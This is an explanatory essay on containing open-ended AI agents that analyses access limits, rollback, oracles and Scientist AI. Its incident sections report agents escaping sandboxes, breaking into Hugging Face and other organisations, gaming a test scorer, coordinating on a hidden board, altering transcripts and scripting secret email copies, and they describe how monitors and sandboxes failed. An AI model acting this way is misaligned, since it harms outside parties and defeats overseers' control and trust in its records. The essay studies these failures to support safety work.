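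Systems at the other extreme never settle into a fixed pattern. In *Safety Must Precede the Deployment of Open-Ended AI Agents*, a position paper for the machine-learning conference ICML 2026, Sheth, Wehner and colleagues (2025) call a system open-ended if its output remains both novel and learnable. Someone who stopped studying the output in January would find later output harder and harder to predict, but would get better at predicting it if they kept studying.

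They define the risk of a future output *A*, as an observer estimates it at time *t*, as

*R*ₜ(*A*) = E[harm from *A* | what the observer knows at time *t*]

An output is acceptably safe if this figure is no higher than a threshold ε. Later outputs may exceed the threshold even if early ones don't, so a system that passes a safety test once may need another test later. However, novelty alone doesn't make a system dangerous. A program that wrote increasingly strange poems, for example, could be open-ended and harmless.

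Sheth and colleagues argue that speed, novelty and safety form an "impossible triangle", in which improving any two makes the third worse. They don't prove this, and a faster safety test might improve both speed and safety. But developers can add features faster than they can check them. Sheth and colleagues cite OpenClaw, an agent program that reportedly gained 300,000 users and more than 5,400 add-on skills within 60 days of launch. A security audit found 512 vulnerabilities in its collection of skills.

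Sheth and colleagues take a milder position than their title suggests. They would accept weaker guarantees in art and games than in medicine or robotics, and they do not want to restrict all development of open-ended systems. Some critics say safety measures would either fail or remove what makes these systems useful. Sheth and colleagues reply that finding risks early can preserve the benefits. This reply answers critics who think caution is a waste of time, but not those who think useful and dangerous discoveries come from the same freedom to explore.

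### Reviewing and testing each change

Sheth and colleagues suggest that people could decide which of a system's results to carry forward. They describe a reported case in which an OpenClaw agent scheduled a nightly job that added new instructions to the file governing its behaviour. People noticed the change in behaviour only two weeks later. If the agent had needed approval to edit that file, someone could have blocked the new instructions on the first night.

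But if an agent writes 40 notes a day and a person spends three minutes reviewing each, the review takes two hours. Sheth and colleagues propose having a simple monitor screen everything and pass doubtful cases to a more capable reviewer. They also suggest limiting how much a system may change at each step, so that each change is easier to understand. Neither would help much with a note that looks harmless, such as the rule to include every relevant record, which led an assistant to send a woman's diagnosis to her employer. No reviewer can read a change to billions of weights, so people have to judge it by how the system behaves.

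Developers can therefore test the system again after each update, as Cursor does. In the earlier illustration, a 1% risk that each update would change the system's goal grew to about 63% over 100 updates. If a test catches nine in ten of these changes, and developers discard the updates that fail, the chance falls to

1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰ ≈ 9.5%

After 1,000 updates, however, it would be back to 63%. At Composer's pace, that would take about seven months.

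This calculation assumes that each harmful change has the same chance of being caught. In practice, a test that misses one kind of change will probably keep missing it. Cursor's engineers were monitoring Composer in use when they noticed its habit of asking needless questions. Sheth and colleagues want tests to change along with the system, and they want people to try to make it fail. Such testing would slow the updates, but the system could still learn most of what it learns now.

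### Expiring memory and earlier versions

An agent's notes could also expire. The rule that led the assistant to disclose the diagnosis was a month old, so a two-week limit would have removed it in time. But the same limit might have caused the assistant to leave out the woman's insurance number at her next appointment. A compromise would be to let her renew the notes she wants to keep, perhaps with a limit on where each one applies.

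Forgetting can also leave an agent less certain about what its user wants. In the off-switch models, this uncertainty gives the agent more reason to ask her before acting. But the agent could also obey less if it forgets why she gives certain orders.

An AI agent should not lose its safety instructions while it works. Sheth and colleagues describe an OpenClaw agent that was working on a user's email and had been told to confirm before acting. When its working memory filled up, the program compressed the contents and lost that instruction. The agent began deleting emails, and the user could not stop it remotely. It acted without confirming because the instruction was gone, not because it had decided that its judgment was better than the user's. Developers can avoid this particular failure by keeping such instructions outside the memory that the agent compresses and having separate software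 enforce them.

If a bad change gets through anyway, developers can return to an earlier version. They need saved copies that the system cannot alter, and a way to restore one that doesn't depend on the system. They also need to know how far back to go. For the nightly job, returning to a version from before the first edit would also discard two weeks of useful learning. Deleting only the bad instructions would keep more of that learning, but the agent might have written other notes while following them. Sheth and colleagues warn that small changes can have cascading effects in open-ended systems, which makes it hard to trace a behaviour to its cause.

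Restoring an earlier version also can't undo what the system has already done. Going back to last month's version would remove the bad rule from the assistant's memory, but the woman's employer would still have her diagnosis.

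## Limiting what a system can do on the internet

The assistant that sent a woman's diagnosis to her employer needed access to her email account to do it. If it had been able to write messages but not send them, she would have had a chance to delete the diagnosis. A limit on acting access is meant to keep a system's bad decisions from affecting anyone else, without changing the system's knowledge or goals. It can therefore help regardless of why the system decides badly, whether from overconfidence about what people want or from a habit picked up in training.

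### From no connection to free use of accounts

Developers and users can choose from roughly six degrees of acting access:

| Acting access | What the system can still do | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| No connection | Use the files and programs on its own computer and answer its users | Someone has to bring it any new information or software |
| A stored copy of the web | Search, browse and practise with applications offline | The copy takes work to build and goes out of date |
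| Reading live pages | Look up current information | Every request tells an outsider something |
| A list of permitted sites | Use a few chosen services | Tasks fail when they need a site that is not on the list |
| Actions that need approval | Prepare almost anything, and carry it out if a person agrees | Someone has to read each request while the system waits |
| Free use of accounts and code | Nearly anything its owner could do online | A mistake can take effect before anyone notices it |

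Full disconnection is especially expensive for developers. According to *OpenAI Cuts Off Frontier AI Models From Live Internet*, former OpenAI researcher Steven Adler told Fortune that physically separating data centres from the internet would mean stationing research teams at those centres around the world. He questioned whether the extra security would justify the cost. Even a disconnected system can influence events through the people who act on its answers.

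A stored copy of the web stops a system from acting on real websites, but the system can still learn from it. An agent that opens an airline's site in the copy can read the fares, fill in the booking form and press the button, but the airline never receives the booking. The agent has still learned how to book a flight, and it could use that skill if developers later connected it to the real site. The copy also contains explanations of how data centres work and stories about machines that disobey, unless someone has filtered them out.

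OpenAI now trains its most advanced models in a copy of this kind, which it calls an "offline world". According to its statement, reprinted in ETV Bharat's *After A String Of Rogue AI Incidents* (2026), models there "can still learn to browse, search, and use applications".

Even reading the live web can have effects, since opening an unsubscribe link may cancel a subscription. A list of permitted sites limits where a system can act, but not what it does there. An agent restricted to one airline's site could still buy forty tickets. Agents can also leave messages for one another on a permitted site that publishes visitors' text. According to Business Standard's *Worries about AI internet takeover gain new urgency among doomsday scenario* (2026), OpenAI has disclosed that some of its agents used a public wiki this way.

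Requiring human approval works best when software enforces it. The Tribune's *Anthropic restricts internet access in internal AI evaluations after Claude bypasses safeguards* reports that Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted an online form despite instructions to stop before submitting it. If the browser had blocked the submission until a person agreed, the model could not have submitted the form without approval.

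Enforced approval also works on a system that, like Rob in the hotel example, expects to do better by not asking. If the booking tool required Alice's confirmation, Rob would have to ask anyway. The main drawback is that approving requests takes Alice's attention. If Rob asks about everything, she may start approving requests without reading them, so it makes sense to require approval mainly for actions that are expensive or hard to undo.

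Safety depends much more on an agent following instructions when it can use accounts freely. Over five days, the security firm NewCore counted 31 attempts by a pair of Grok Bot agents, an xAI product, to open apps through its employees' accounts. Daily Caller News Foundation's *These AI Agents Are Clawing For Your Data* reports that one owner had told the bot four times not to act on its own. The bot disregarded those instructions, but the attempts did not reach any employee data.

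### What agents reached in 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing its models on ExploitGym, a set of tasks that measure how well an agent can exploit software flaws. The agents ran in sandboxes, isolated virtual computers meant to keep them off the internet and, in these tests, apart from one another. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that agents went beyond their assigned tasks, escaped the sandboxes, and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. They ran code on dozens of its servers, obtained some private data, and then gained full control of one of OpenAI's own research clusters.

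Later that month, Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had broken into three outside organisations during tests. Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’: Stuart Russell’s warning about AI agents rings true* says someone had connected the models to the internet by mistake. Claude Opus 4.7 was supposed to attack a fictional target, but reached a real business with a similar name, downloaded user data and deleted records. An internal research model compromised accounts unrelated to its test before it backed off. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package outside the test, and real systems installed it.

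The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, found further cases in August. *AI Agents Security Breach Hit 10 Orgs in 2026* (Cross, 2026) reports that agents took unauthorised actions on the live internet in 10 of 122 test runs. Hindustan Times reports 19 such actions, 17 by Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and says the models tended to use social engineering (manipulating people) to get the results they sought. The rate of about 8% comes from security evaluations, so it is a poor guide to ordinary use.

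Another case involved an Australian portal for Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. YAC News' *OpenAI's Agents Went Rogue and Broke Into Government Systems Across Three Continents* (2026) reports that an OpenAI agent opened non-public files and wrote files to an internal government server. Permission to read public pages would not cover either action. Australia began a forensic investigation, and its findings may change this account.

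In October, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) described less serious cases, some on websites run by US government agencies. In some cases, Claude worked around a restriction to reach data that required a fee or an access token. Anthropic says the cases it has found so far had minimal real-world impact.

The limits in the main cases failed for different reasons. A setup mistake left Anthropic's models online, so the intended limit did not exist. OpenAI's sandboxes restricted the agents, but the agents could use an internal service for installing software, and that service had its own internet connection. In the UK tests, the agents apparently already had live internet access, and they broke a rule limiting how they could use it.

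The number of agents also matters. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) says that OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents in the ExploitGym tests. Suppose each of 20,000 agents independently had a 1 in 10,000 chance of finding a way out. The chance that at least one would succeed is

1 − 0.9999²⁰⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 86%

If one agent found a way out of the sandbox, the others could use it too, because the agents had worked out how to share discoveries. A sandbox that almost always contains a single agent may therefore be much too weak for a test with many agents.

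### Whether the agents decided against obeying people

METR, which evaluates AI models, investigated the Hugging Face attack with a researcher from the AI safety group Redwood Research. They found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. The main motive seemed to be learning how ExploitGym's automatic scorer worked.

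Many agents had tasks that were impossible to complete as intended. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board were among those 198. The agents soon found a way to get the correct answers by cheating, but they believed that the scorer would also check how they had obtained them. They attacked Hugging Face largely to find a way around this check, but OpenAI had never built it into its version of the scorer, so the attack did not improve their scores.

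Some agents recognised that they were exceeding their task. One called the attack "arguably unauthorized" in its reasoning, but continued because the attack might lead to a solution. Another stopped because its instructions did not cover real systems at Hugging Face. When a different agent then posted the word "GO" with a six-minute deadline, the agent that had stopped treated this as authorisation to go beyond its task, although the other agent had no authority to give it.

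Other agents refused to take part, one because the attack was "clearly unethical". OpenAI also found that a model's tendency to attack infrastructure during ExploitGym could fall more than a hundredfold when it ran with the instructions and other parts of ChatGPT's harness. If a model had a settled aim of defying people, its behaviour would probably not depend so heavily on the harness, although it might also behave better because it recognised the setting as a public product.

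Vishal Misra, a computer scientist at Columbia University, told the Associated Press that the agents "did exactly what they were trained to do" and communicated because training had rewarded them for it. OpenAI's findings partly support him. It thinks the unauthorised messages grew out of training in which agents worked together, and it found that one of the training runs behind the main model had rewarded increasingly complex cheating. But OpenAI had not meant to teach agents to contact one another secretly or attack other companies. If Misra is right about the cause, a reward produced unwanted habits, as it did in Cursor's Composer, and the agents were still misaligned.

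Juan Andres Guerrero-Saade, a security researcher who sits on OpenAI's Frontier Risk Council, called the attack an example of negligence, not of a super-capable AI going rogue. There is good evidence of carelessness. In late May, an internal team had noticed message-board activity and unauthorized internet access, and Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company failed to act on several warning signs. OpenAI had not applied its reasoning monitors to these tests. It estimates that its current monitors would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face.

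Negligence let the agents get out, but it doesn't explain why they kept looking for a way. OpenAI says that earlier models usually stopped at a restriction and returned to the user, while a newer, more persistent model often kept trying. That persistence is useful when a programming job is difficult but possible. When the task is impossible, it can lead the model to treat every restriction as another part of the problem. Anthropic's record includes a contrasting case, in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 entered an outside system and read a user's personal information after its attempts to abort failed because it had no working way to stop.

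Other people see the attack as an early loss of control. Stuart Russell said in November that "significant loss of control events" were already happening. A United Nations scientific panel defines loss of control as people being unable to reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous system. OpenAI failed to constrain its agents for several days. Once it noticed them on 19 July, it began stopping their runs, and its account mentions none that resisted. By the panel's definition, this looks like a temporary and partial loss of control.

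A more lasting loss would be possible if agents could run on computers their developer did not control. Anthony Aguirre, who heads the nonprofit Future of Life Institute, suggests that an agent could buy time on another company's computers, where its developer could not switch it off. John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, considers a takeover of the internet unlikely anytime soon because the most capable models need massive data centres to run. Even if Thickstun is right, agents can do serious damage while running on their developer's machines. Denying agents access to payment accounts would make it harder for them to buy computer time, but they might steal money or hack the computers instead.

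The investigation is limited because METR and Redwood relied heavily on AI agents, which were often unreliable, to analyse about 1,300 long transcripts. Agents had also altered some of the records, leaving small falsifications in about 7% of the transcripts, although Greenblatt (2026) says in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that agents "only rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans". They were mostly trying to fool the scorer, but people rely on the same records to find out what an agent has done.

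The Hugging Face attack is good evidence for step 3 in its instrumental form, because some agents put their task ahead of a limit they had recognised. This fits instrumental convergence, though the reward for cheating probably contributed. The evidence does not show that any agent had a final goal of its own or had concluded that people were unfit to give it orders. The attack also did not test whether these agents would obey a direct order to stop, because OpenAI only discovered what they were doing afterwards.

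### What developers changed

OpenAI paused reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release and put its largest planned training run on hold. It added stronger barriers between its research systems and the internet, and required monitoring of models' reasoning in more of its training and tests. For the most severe alerts, staff must pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. The company also began rewarding models for recognising a broken task, asking for clarification or stopping safely instead of persisting.

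Despite these measures, on 20 September a research model used a configuration error to get out of the offline world and gain limited access to the live internet. OpenAI paused training again and had teams of its own agents try to break out. The agents found no route to the internet that they could easily exploit while hiding from OpenAI's monitors, but they found ways to escape virtual machines and to communicate between isolated tasks. OpenAI strengthened its defences and resumed training on 1 October.

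The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that two outside reviewers, METR and Redwood, found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal system, including one that could have hidden hundreds of an agent's actions from monitoring. OpenAI says it has fixed all the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but the reviewers had not verified this. OpenAI has also told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents.

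Anthropic has restricted live internet access across its internal evaluations until it can establish that its safeguards and monitoring are reliable. It moved some public tests offline and stopped running others. In testing, its new detection tools blocked all the cases it had reported in October, but they may miss new ones. The company is also addressing models' habit of working around restrictions on their tools by removing or correcting training exercises that reward it.

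In December 2026, the strictest of these limits apply to models in development, while agents the public uses still work on the live web. ETV Bharat notes that OpenAI builds many of its new models for agents such as Dots, which browse the web and run apps. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* explains that research differs from customer use because models in development may not have finished their safety training. That is a reason to be stricter in research, but it assumes that finished training will work in situations developers have not tested.

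On 18 November, OpenAI disclosed another case, in which one of its agents wrote scripts to secretly copy outgoing email to an unauthorised recipient but never ran them. OpenAI suspects that the behaviour came from training meant to help models resist prompt injection, in which strangers plant instructions in text that an agent reads. Outsiders are also trying to impose limits. The messaging app Signal has blocked screenshots to make it harder for agents on a phone to read private messages, and California and other states are suing OpenAI over its alleged lack of safety measures.

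### Whether anyone can prove that a system is harmless

OpenAI's break-out exercises can find holes in a sandbox but cannot prove that none remain. A general procedure for determining whether any given AI system would cause harm if run would provide stronger assurance, but Manuel Alfonseca and colleagues argued in *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (2021) that no such procedure is possible.

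Their argument uses a famous result about computer programs. Suppose someone had a checker that always gave the right answer about whether a program would harm people. Now take any program *T* and any input *i*, and write a new program with two steps:

1. Run *T* on *i* in a simulation that cannot affect anyone.
2. If *T* ever finishes, do something harmful.

If *T* runs forever, the new program never reaches the second step. Therefore

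the new program causes harm ⇔ *T* finishes on input *i*

The checker could then determine whether any given program would eventually finish. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can do this for every program and input, so the checker cannot exist. This holds however capable the checker is, so even a more intelligent AI could not perfectly judge every other AI.

But the proof only rules out a single procedure that is right about every possible program. Engineers can still prove things about some particular programs, such as one that adds two numbers and then stops, especially if they design them to be easy to analyse. A checker could also be useful if it approved only the programs it could prove harmless. It would reject some harmless programs, but that may be acceptable if developers can rewrite them in a simpler form.

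Engineers can also limit what a system does without predicting its behaviour. Suppose a hospital's stock-control system can send only messages from a fixed list of 200, such as an order to restock a particular ward, and at most ten a day. A small program between the system and the network blocks everything else. Engineers can check that program and consider the harm that ten such messages a day could do, even if they don't understand the AI that chooses them. The drawback is that the system cannot report a problem that nobody anticipated.

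Alfonseca and colleagues' result also relies on programs that can run with unlimited time and memory. Whether a particular computer will send a forbidden message in the next hour is a finite question, but answering it by checking every possible case could still take far too long. A general ban on harm would also require defining harm precisely. A rule about which messages may leave the computer is much easier to state and check.

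Even a correct proof depends on its assumptions. For example, a proof that two programs cannot exchange information may assume that the hardware keeps them apart. OpenAI's agents found that they could communicate through shared hardware, so engineers would have to include the hardware in the proof or run each program on a separate machine.

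## Building narrow systems instead of general ones

The hospital's stock-control system can manage with 200 fixed messages because it has only one job. If it also had to answer patients' questions and negotiate with suppliers, it would need to write messages that nobody had planned for. Limits on connections get harder to keep as a system's task gets wider, so some researchers propose limiting the task as well. They disagree about whether to leave out knowledge of other fields, the power to act, the ability to change after release, or the pursuit of goals.

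### One domain at a time

A narrow system does one kind of task, and can do it far better than people. In chapter 3 of *Architects of Intelligence* (2018), Stuart J. Russell discussed two examples with the writer Martin Ford. One is AlphaZero, which can't drive a car or play poker, where some cards are hidden. The other helps monitor the treaty that bans nuclear tests. Its designers wrote down how seismic waves travel and how reliable the detection stations are. The system combines this information with each day's readings to estimate what shook the ground, where, and whether it was a nuclear explosion.

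Like AlphaZero, the monitoring system lacks the wide reading in step 2 of the worry and the acting access in step 4.

Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, wants to take this approach much further. In *Towards Humanist Superintelligence*, an essay from November 2025, he proposed building systems that surpass people in particular fields, such as medicine, instead of one unlimited system with a high degree of autonomy. He doubted that anyone knew how to contain the unlimited kind. Earlier that year, Microsoft had reported a system that diagnosed about 85% of a set of difficult published cases, compared with an average of 20% for doctors working without colleagues or textbooks. But the system got its best results by directing a general language model, OpenAI's o3. Although the system's task was narrow, o3 had been trained on as wide a range of text as any chatbot, so the result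 is evidence for limiting step 4 but not step 2.

Giving a system a narrow task also does not determine how much it decides for itself. Adewumi and colleagues object to full autonomy rather than to breadth. They fear that an AI that develops its own objectives could replace the goal people gave it with a harmful one. They also think autonomous weapons could threaten humanity even if people set the objectives. Such a weapon may have only one job. They therefore want people to keep meaningful control, which for weapons includes the power to suspend an attack. They give 12 arguments and 15 reported examples of misaligned values and other risks, but no system that puts meaningful control into practice.

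### Oracles

An oracle is an AI that only answers questions. Stuart Armstrong, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom examined the idea in *Thinking Inside the Box* (2012). If a town asks an oracle how to prevent floods, it might describe a dam, but people decide whether to build one. In 2018 Russell favoured an oracle with no internet access. In *Human Compatible* (2019) he wrote that if he knew superintelligence was only ten years away, he would choose an oracle because it would be simpler to control than a general system.

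The design denies step 4 as far as it can, but the oracle's answers can still affect the world. *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI* warns that an oracle could trap or manipulate people, or that people could come to depend on it. The plan for the dam might include control software that the town's engineers don't fully understand. Installing it would give the oracle some of the acting access that its designers withheld. The paper still describes oracles as strictly safer than general AIs, partly because developers can add further precautions.

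The way developers reward an oracle can also give it a reason to influence people. Suppose they reward accurate forecasts, and a bank's customers ask whether the bank will fail. A forecast of failure could start a run that causes the bank to fail. One proposed solution is to seal a random share of the answers, say one in a hundred, before anyone reads them. Developers later compare the sealed answers with what happened and base the reward only on their accuracy. The oracle then gains nothing by influencing its readers, because answers that people read never earn a reward.

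This approach works only for questions whose answers developers can later check. It also predicts only what would happen if nobody read the forecast. That is fine for tomorrow's weather, but less useful to a customer who wants to know what will happen once the forecast is public.

A chatbot with no tools is a weak oracle, and millions of people have used one. Nobody has tested an oracle much more intelligent than its users, which is the case the precautions are for. Many chatbots can now also search the web and run code, so they no longer fit the definition.

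### Comprehensive AI services

In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) argues that general intelligence doesn't have to be a single agent. People could get the same benefits from a growing collection of AI services, including services that help develop new ones. Some of these services might be agents, but with stable, bounded tasks.

Drexler's main example is translation. A superb translator would need to know a great deal about psychology, history and engineering, but its job ends once it has turned one text into another. To translate a novel about a robot revolt, the system has to understand why the robots rebel, but it has no use for their reasons when the translation is done. He concludes that developers can limit what a system does without limiting what it knows.

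He also separates development from use. A fleet of self-driving cars might send its records to a development centre, which trains an improved version, tests it and sends it back. The cars benefit from the fleet's millions of miles of experience, but none of them modifies itself on the road. This design removes step 1 for the systems that people use and limits step 4 by giving each system a bounded task, but it leaves step 2 in place.

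Events since 2019 partly support his view, since most developers of language models keep training separate from use. But Cursor's Composer learned unwanted behaviors even though its developers test each version before release, so this separation does not guarantee that people will find every fault.

Drexler also expected general agents to offer no unique and substantial value. Companies now sell agents that use one model to translate, write code and book travel, which counts against that forecast. However, most of these products are not the open-ended, self-transforming agents he mainly had in mind. He accepts that AI services also carry risks, because they could help malicious people or make it easier to build a dangerous agent.

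### Scientist AI

In 2023, Bengio expressed a preference for systems that understand the world without acting in it, and he has since turned that preference into a research programme. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposes a "Scientist AI" that would explain events and estimate probabilities but pursue no goals. Bengio founded LawZero, a nonprofit in Montreal, to build it. LawZero's *Research* page divides agency into intelligence, the means to act, and the pursuit of goals. LawZero plans to increase intelligence while limiting the other two.

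Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, describe how this would work:

1. Software labels the training text according to what it is evidence of. If a company's press release claims that a drug is safe, the software records that the company made the claim, not that the drug is safe. Direct measurements and mathematical proofs count as facts.
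2. A model called the Predictor learns to explain these records. The drug may be safe, or the company may just want to sell it. The Predictor estimates how likely each explanation is, given the other evidence.
3. Developers train the Predictor on a fixed set of data. They never reward it for what happens after people read its answers.
4. Before releasing an answer, separate software asks the Predictor how much the answer would add to the risk of harm. If it would add too much, the software withholds the answer.

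The final check measures risk in log-odds, ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)), where *p* is the probability of harm. Suppose this probability is 0.1% if the software withholds an answer and 1% if it releases the answer. Releasing it would raise the log-odds by about 2.3, so with a limit of 1 on the increase, the software would withhold the answer.

The design mainly blocks step 3. A language model that learns to continue stories about rebellious machines may start to behave like them, whereas the Predictor would treat the stories as evidence of what people write. It would also keep no memory between questions and could learn from new evidence only through another training run, so step 1 would not hold during use. It could still read as widely as any other model.

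Bengio and colleagues prove a limit on the chance that training produces a dangerous Predictor:

chance of a dangerous Predictor ≤ *C* × *R*

If all the Predictors possible before training were sorted into groups whose members fit the data about equally well, *R* would be the largest share of dangerous Predictors in any group. *C* is the most that training could multiply that share. For illustration, if *R* were one in a billion and *C* were 1,000, the chance of getting a dangerous Predictor would be at most one in a million.

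The paper argues that *R* is tiny because a dangerous Predictor would have to underestimate harm in a coordinated way across many answers, which is very unlikely to happen by accident. It argues that *C* is small because training never rewards the consequences of an answer. The paper supports both claims with plausible arguments rather than measurements. The proof also leaves out harms that a single modest error could cause.

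A harder problem is that a Predictor might contain a hidden planner that writes honest-looking explanations. Bengio and colleagues admit that they haven't fully solved this, but argue that the planner would either show up in the explanations or have to make a consistent pattern of errors, which training penalises. That is less reassuring if the errors concern questions that rarely come up in training, because the penalty might then be small.

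The safety argument does not cover deliberate misuse, honest mistakes, or agents that someone builds on top of the Predictor. The labelling step has a list of requirements but no finished method yet. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) calls the result a formal case that rests on assumptions and proposes experiments to test them. According to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*, LawZero plans to demonstrate its first working products in 2027, beginning with a guardrail that blocks harmful actions by other AI systems. BetaKit's *Yoshua Bengio’s LawZero receives $300 million backing from Canada and Germany* reports that the Canadian and German governments will pay for more researchers and computing power at LawZero.

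### A drug-discovery system built two ways

A laboratory that wants a new antibiotic could build a narrow system like the one Jonathan Stokes and colleagues described in 2020. They trained a neural network on 2,335 molecules, each labeled by whether it stopped the bacterium *E. coli* from growing. The network then scored about 6,000 other compounds, and the researchers tested the most promising. One of these, which they named halicin, killed a range of bacteria and cleared infections in mice.

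The laboratory could instead use a general agent. *Can an AI Scientist really discover knowledge?* (2026), from the British research funding agency ARIA, describes AI systems joined to automated laboratories that form a hypothesis, design and run an experiment, study the results and start again. Zitnik's *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery* (2026) reports that laboratory tests have confirmed several findings by AI scientists, but that evidence for the complete cycle is often still anecdotal.

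| | Narrow screening system | General research agent |
|---|---|---|
| What it must know about people | At most, which molecules harm human cells | What the project leader wants, what she may spend, who approves orders and which side effects patients would accept |
| What it can change | A ranked list of molecules | Orders, laboratory robots, messages to staff and its own notes |
| What it cannot do | Read a new paper, order a chemical or suspect that a sample was contaminated | Make bacteria grow faster, or give consent on a patient's behalf |

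In the sixth week, the project leader suspects contamination and orders a stop. The screening system has no plan for the seventh week that the order would disrupt. The agent has experiments under way and access to the robots, and it may have concluded from its reading that the samples are fine. It might stop at once, but its developers have to make sure of that, which they don't have to do for the screening system.

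The agent also does much more of the work. With the screening system, chemists have to choose the training data, order the compounds, run the tests and decide what to try next.

A Scientist AI might take over some of that work without becoming an agent. Suppose an antibiotic works either by damaging the bacterium's wall or by blocking one of its enzymes, and both are equally likely. One experiment would point to the right explanation 90% of the time, and a cheaper one 60% of the time. The Predictor could provide these figures, ordinary software could rank the experiments by how much information they would yield per dollar, and a person would then choose. Bengio and colleagues argue that this kind of experimental design makes reinforcement-learning agents unnecessary for scientific discovery. That may be true for choosing experiments, but someone or something still has to carry them out.

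Making a system narrow gives little protection against a person who wants to use it for harm. In 2022 Fabio Urbina and colleagues, who used AI to design medicines, described changing their narrow system to favour toxic molecules instead of avoiding them. The system did exactly what they asked, and in under six hours it produced 40,000 candidates, including the nerve agent VX.

### Whether buyers will insist on agents

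The writer Gwern Branwen argued in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016) that systems that only give advice will lose out to systems that act. An agent doesn't have to wait for a person to carry out each step. It can also become more capable by choosing which information to gather, which calculations to run and which experiments to learn from.

How much human approval slows an AI agent depends on the work. Suppose a programming job has 20 steps, each step takes the agent ten minutes, and a person needs four hours to approve each one. The agent finishes in a little over three hours if it works alone and in about 83 if it waits for approvals. Now suppose each step also includes a laboratory test that takes three days. The agent then needs about 1,443 hours alone and about 1,523 with approvals, which is about 6% more. Zitnik describes biomedical tests as slow, costly and only partly informative,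 so human approval may be practical there even where it would make a programming service too slow to be useful. She also expects scientists to choose which experiments to pursue.

Giving a system more freedom doesn't always improve its results. ARIA (2026) tested an AI system called Albert in four configurations. The simplest could only make direct tool calls, and the most complex could write its own code and keep a long-term memory of its strategies. The added complexity brought almost no automatic benefit. This is only weak evidence against Branwen's argument, because even the simplest version could use tools.

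Drexler replies that an adviser can present several options with their costs, benefits and risks, and that competition gives people little reason to hand over strategic decisions. A company can take an hour to decide whether to build a factory, however quickly its rivals write software. But most tasks people give agents are small and frequent, so an hour's delay on each would matter. Agents sell in large numbers, which suggests that Branwen was broadly right about demand.

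### When narrow parts add up to a general system

Suppose a company buys a model that only answers questions, a program that runs commands and a service that makes payments. A programmer writes a short loop that asks the model for the next command, runs it and reports the result back. The company now has an agent that can spend money, although none of the three products is an agent on its own. Auto-GPT did something similar with the language models of 2023.

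Drexler argues that a collection of services need not behave like one agent with one goal, but he says the conditions for preventing agent-like behaviour need more study. The safety proof for the Predictor applies to one Predictor at a time, and Bengio and colleagues leave open whether it would hold when several interact. Bengio hopes to go beyond a pure predictor, and writes in *Introducing LawZero* that he wants to explore using Scientist AI as a foundation for safe agents.

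One reply is that the connections are easier to control than the model. The company can see that it has added a payment service, and it can require approval for each payment or limit the loop to ten steps. Bengio and colleagues similarly suggest limiting an agent's knowledge, its range of actions and how far ahead it can plan. These limits work if the person who assembles the parts wants them. A supplier that releases a capable model for anyone to download can't control what others attach to it.

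### Whether narrow excellence needs broad training

Microsoft's diagnostic system relied on a general model, and Drexler's ideal translator would need to know about almost everything. If the best doctor, translator or legal adviser always needs broad training, a system that knows only its own field may be a poor product.

AlphaZero and the antibiotic network didn't need broad knowledge, because both had exact data about a well-defined problem and neither had to understand language. But a system that reads patients' descriptions of their pain has to understand a great deal about ordinary life, including why a frightened patient might not tell the truth. A developer can restrict such a system to medical questions, but it will still contain knowledge and attitudes from the rest of its training. Its limits depend on the software around it and on its trained habits, and either can fail.

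Developers could use the general system only to build a narrow one. A general model might read thousands of papers and prepare the training data for a small network that scores molecules. The laboratory would then use only the network. This keeps the finished product simple, although the developers would still need to control the general model while it prepared the data.

### Restraint when others do not follow

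A company that builds only narrow systems doesn't stop its competitors from building general agents. If those agents earn more, the company may also lose the money and staff it needs to influence the industry. Suleyman's employer sells general AI assistants, so even that company doesn't fully follow his proposal.

In the interview with Ford, Russell was optimistic that manufacturers would have to solve some version of the control problem to sell their products. Nobody will keep an assistant that books a hotel room for $20,000 a night, or a household robot that cooks the cat because it doesn't know how much the family loves it. But Russell also warned that some developers might pursue capability and ignore safety. Buyers also notice harm to their own households more readily than harm to strangers. OpenAI's customers would have had no reason to notice the attack on Hugging Face, which happened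 during an internal test.

LawZero's guardrail partly addresses this problem. Bengio and colleagues would prefer that companies not build general agents, but if companies do, a Scientist AI could check the agents' proposed actions. A company could then make its product somewhat safer without giving it up. However, each check would take time, and the guardrail would sometimes block harmless actions. The developers who most need the guardrail might also be the least willing to install it.

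Adewumi and colleagues want human oversight to be a general rule, not a choice for each company. A law could impose the same costs on every company within a country, and an agreement between countries could extend the rule to companies elsewhere. Regulators would be able to check a limit on a system's messages more easily than a limit on its objectives.
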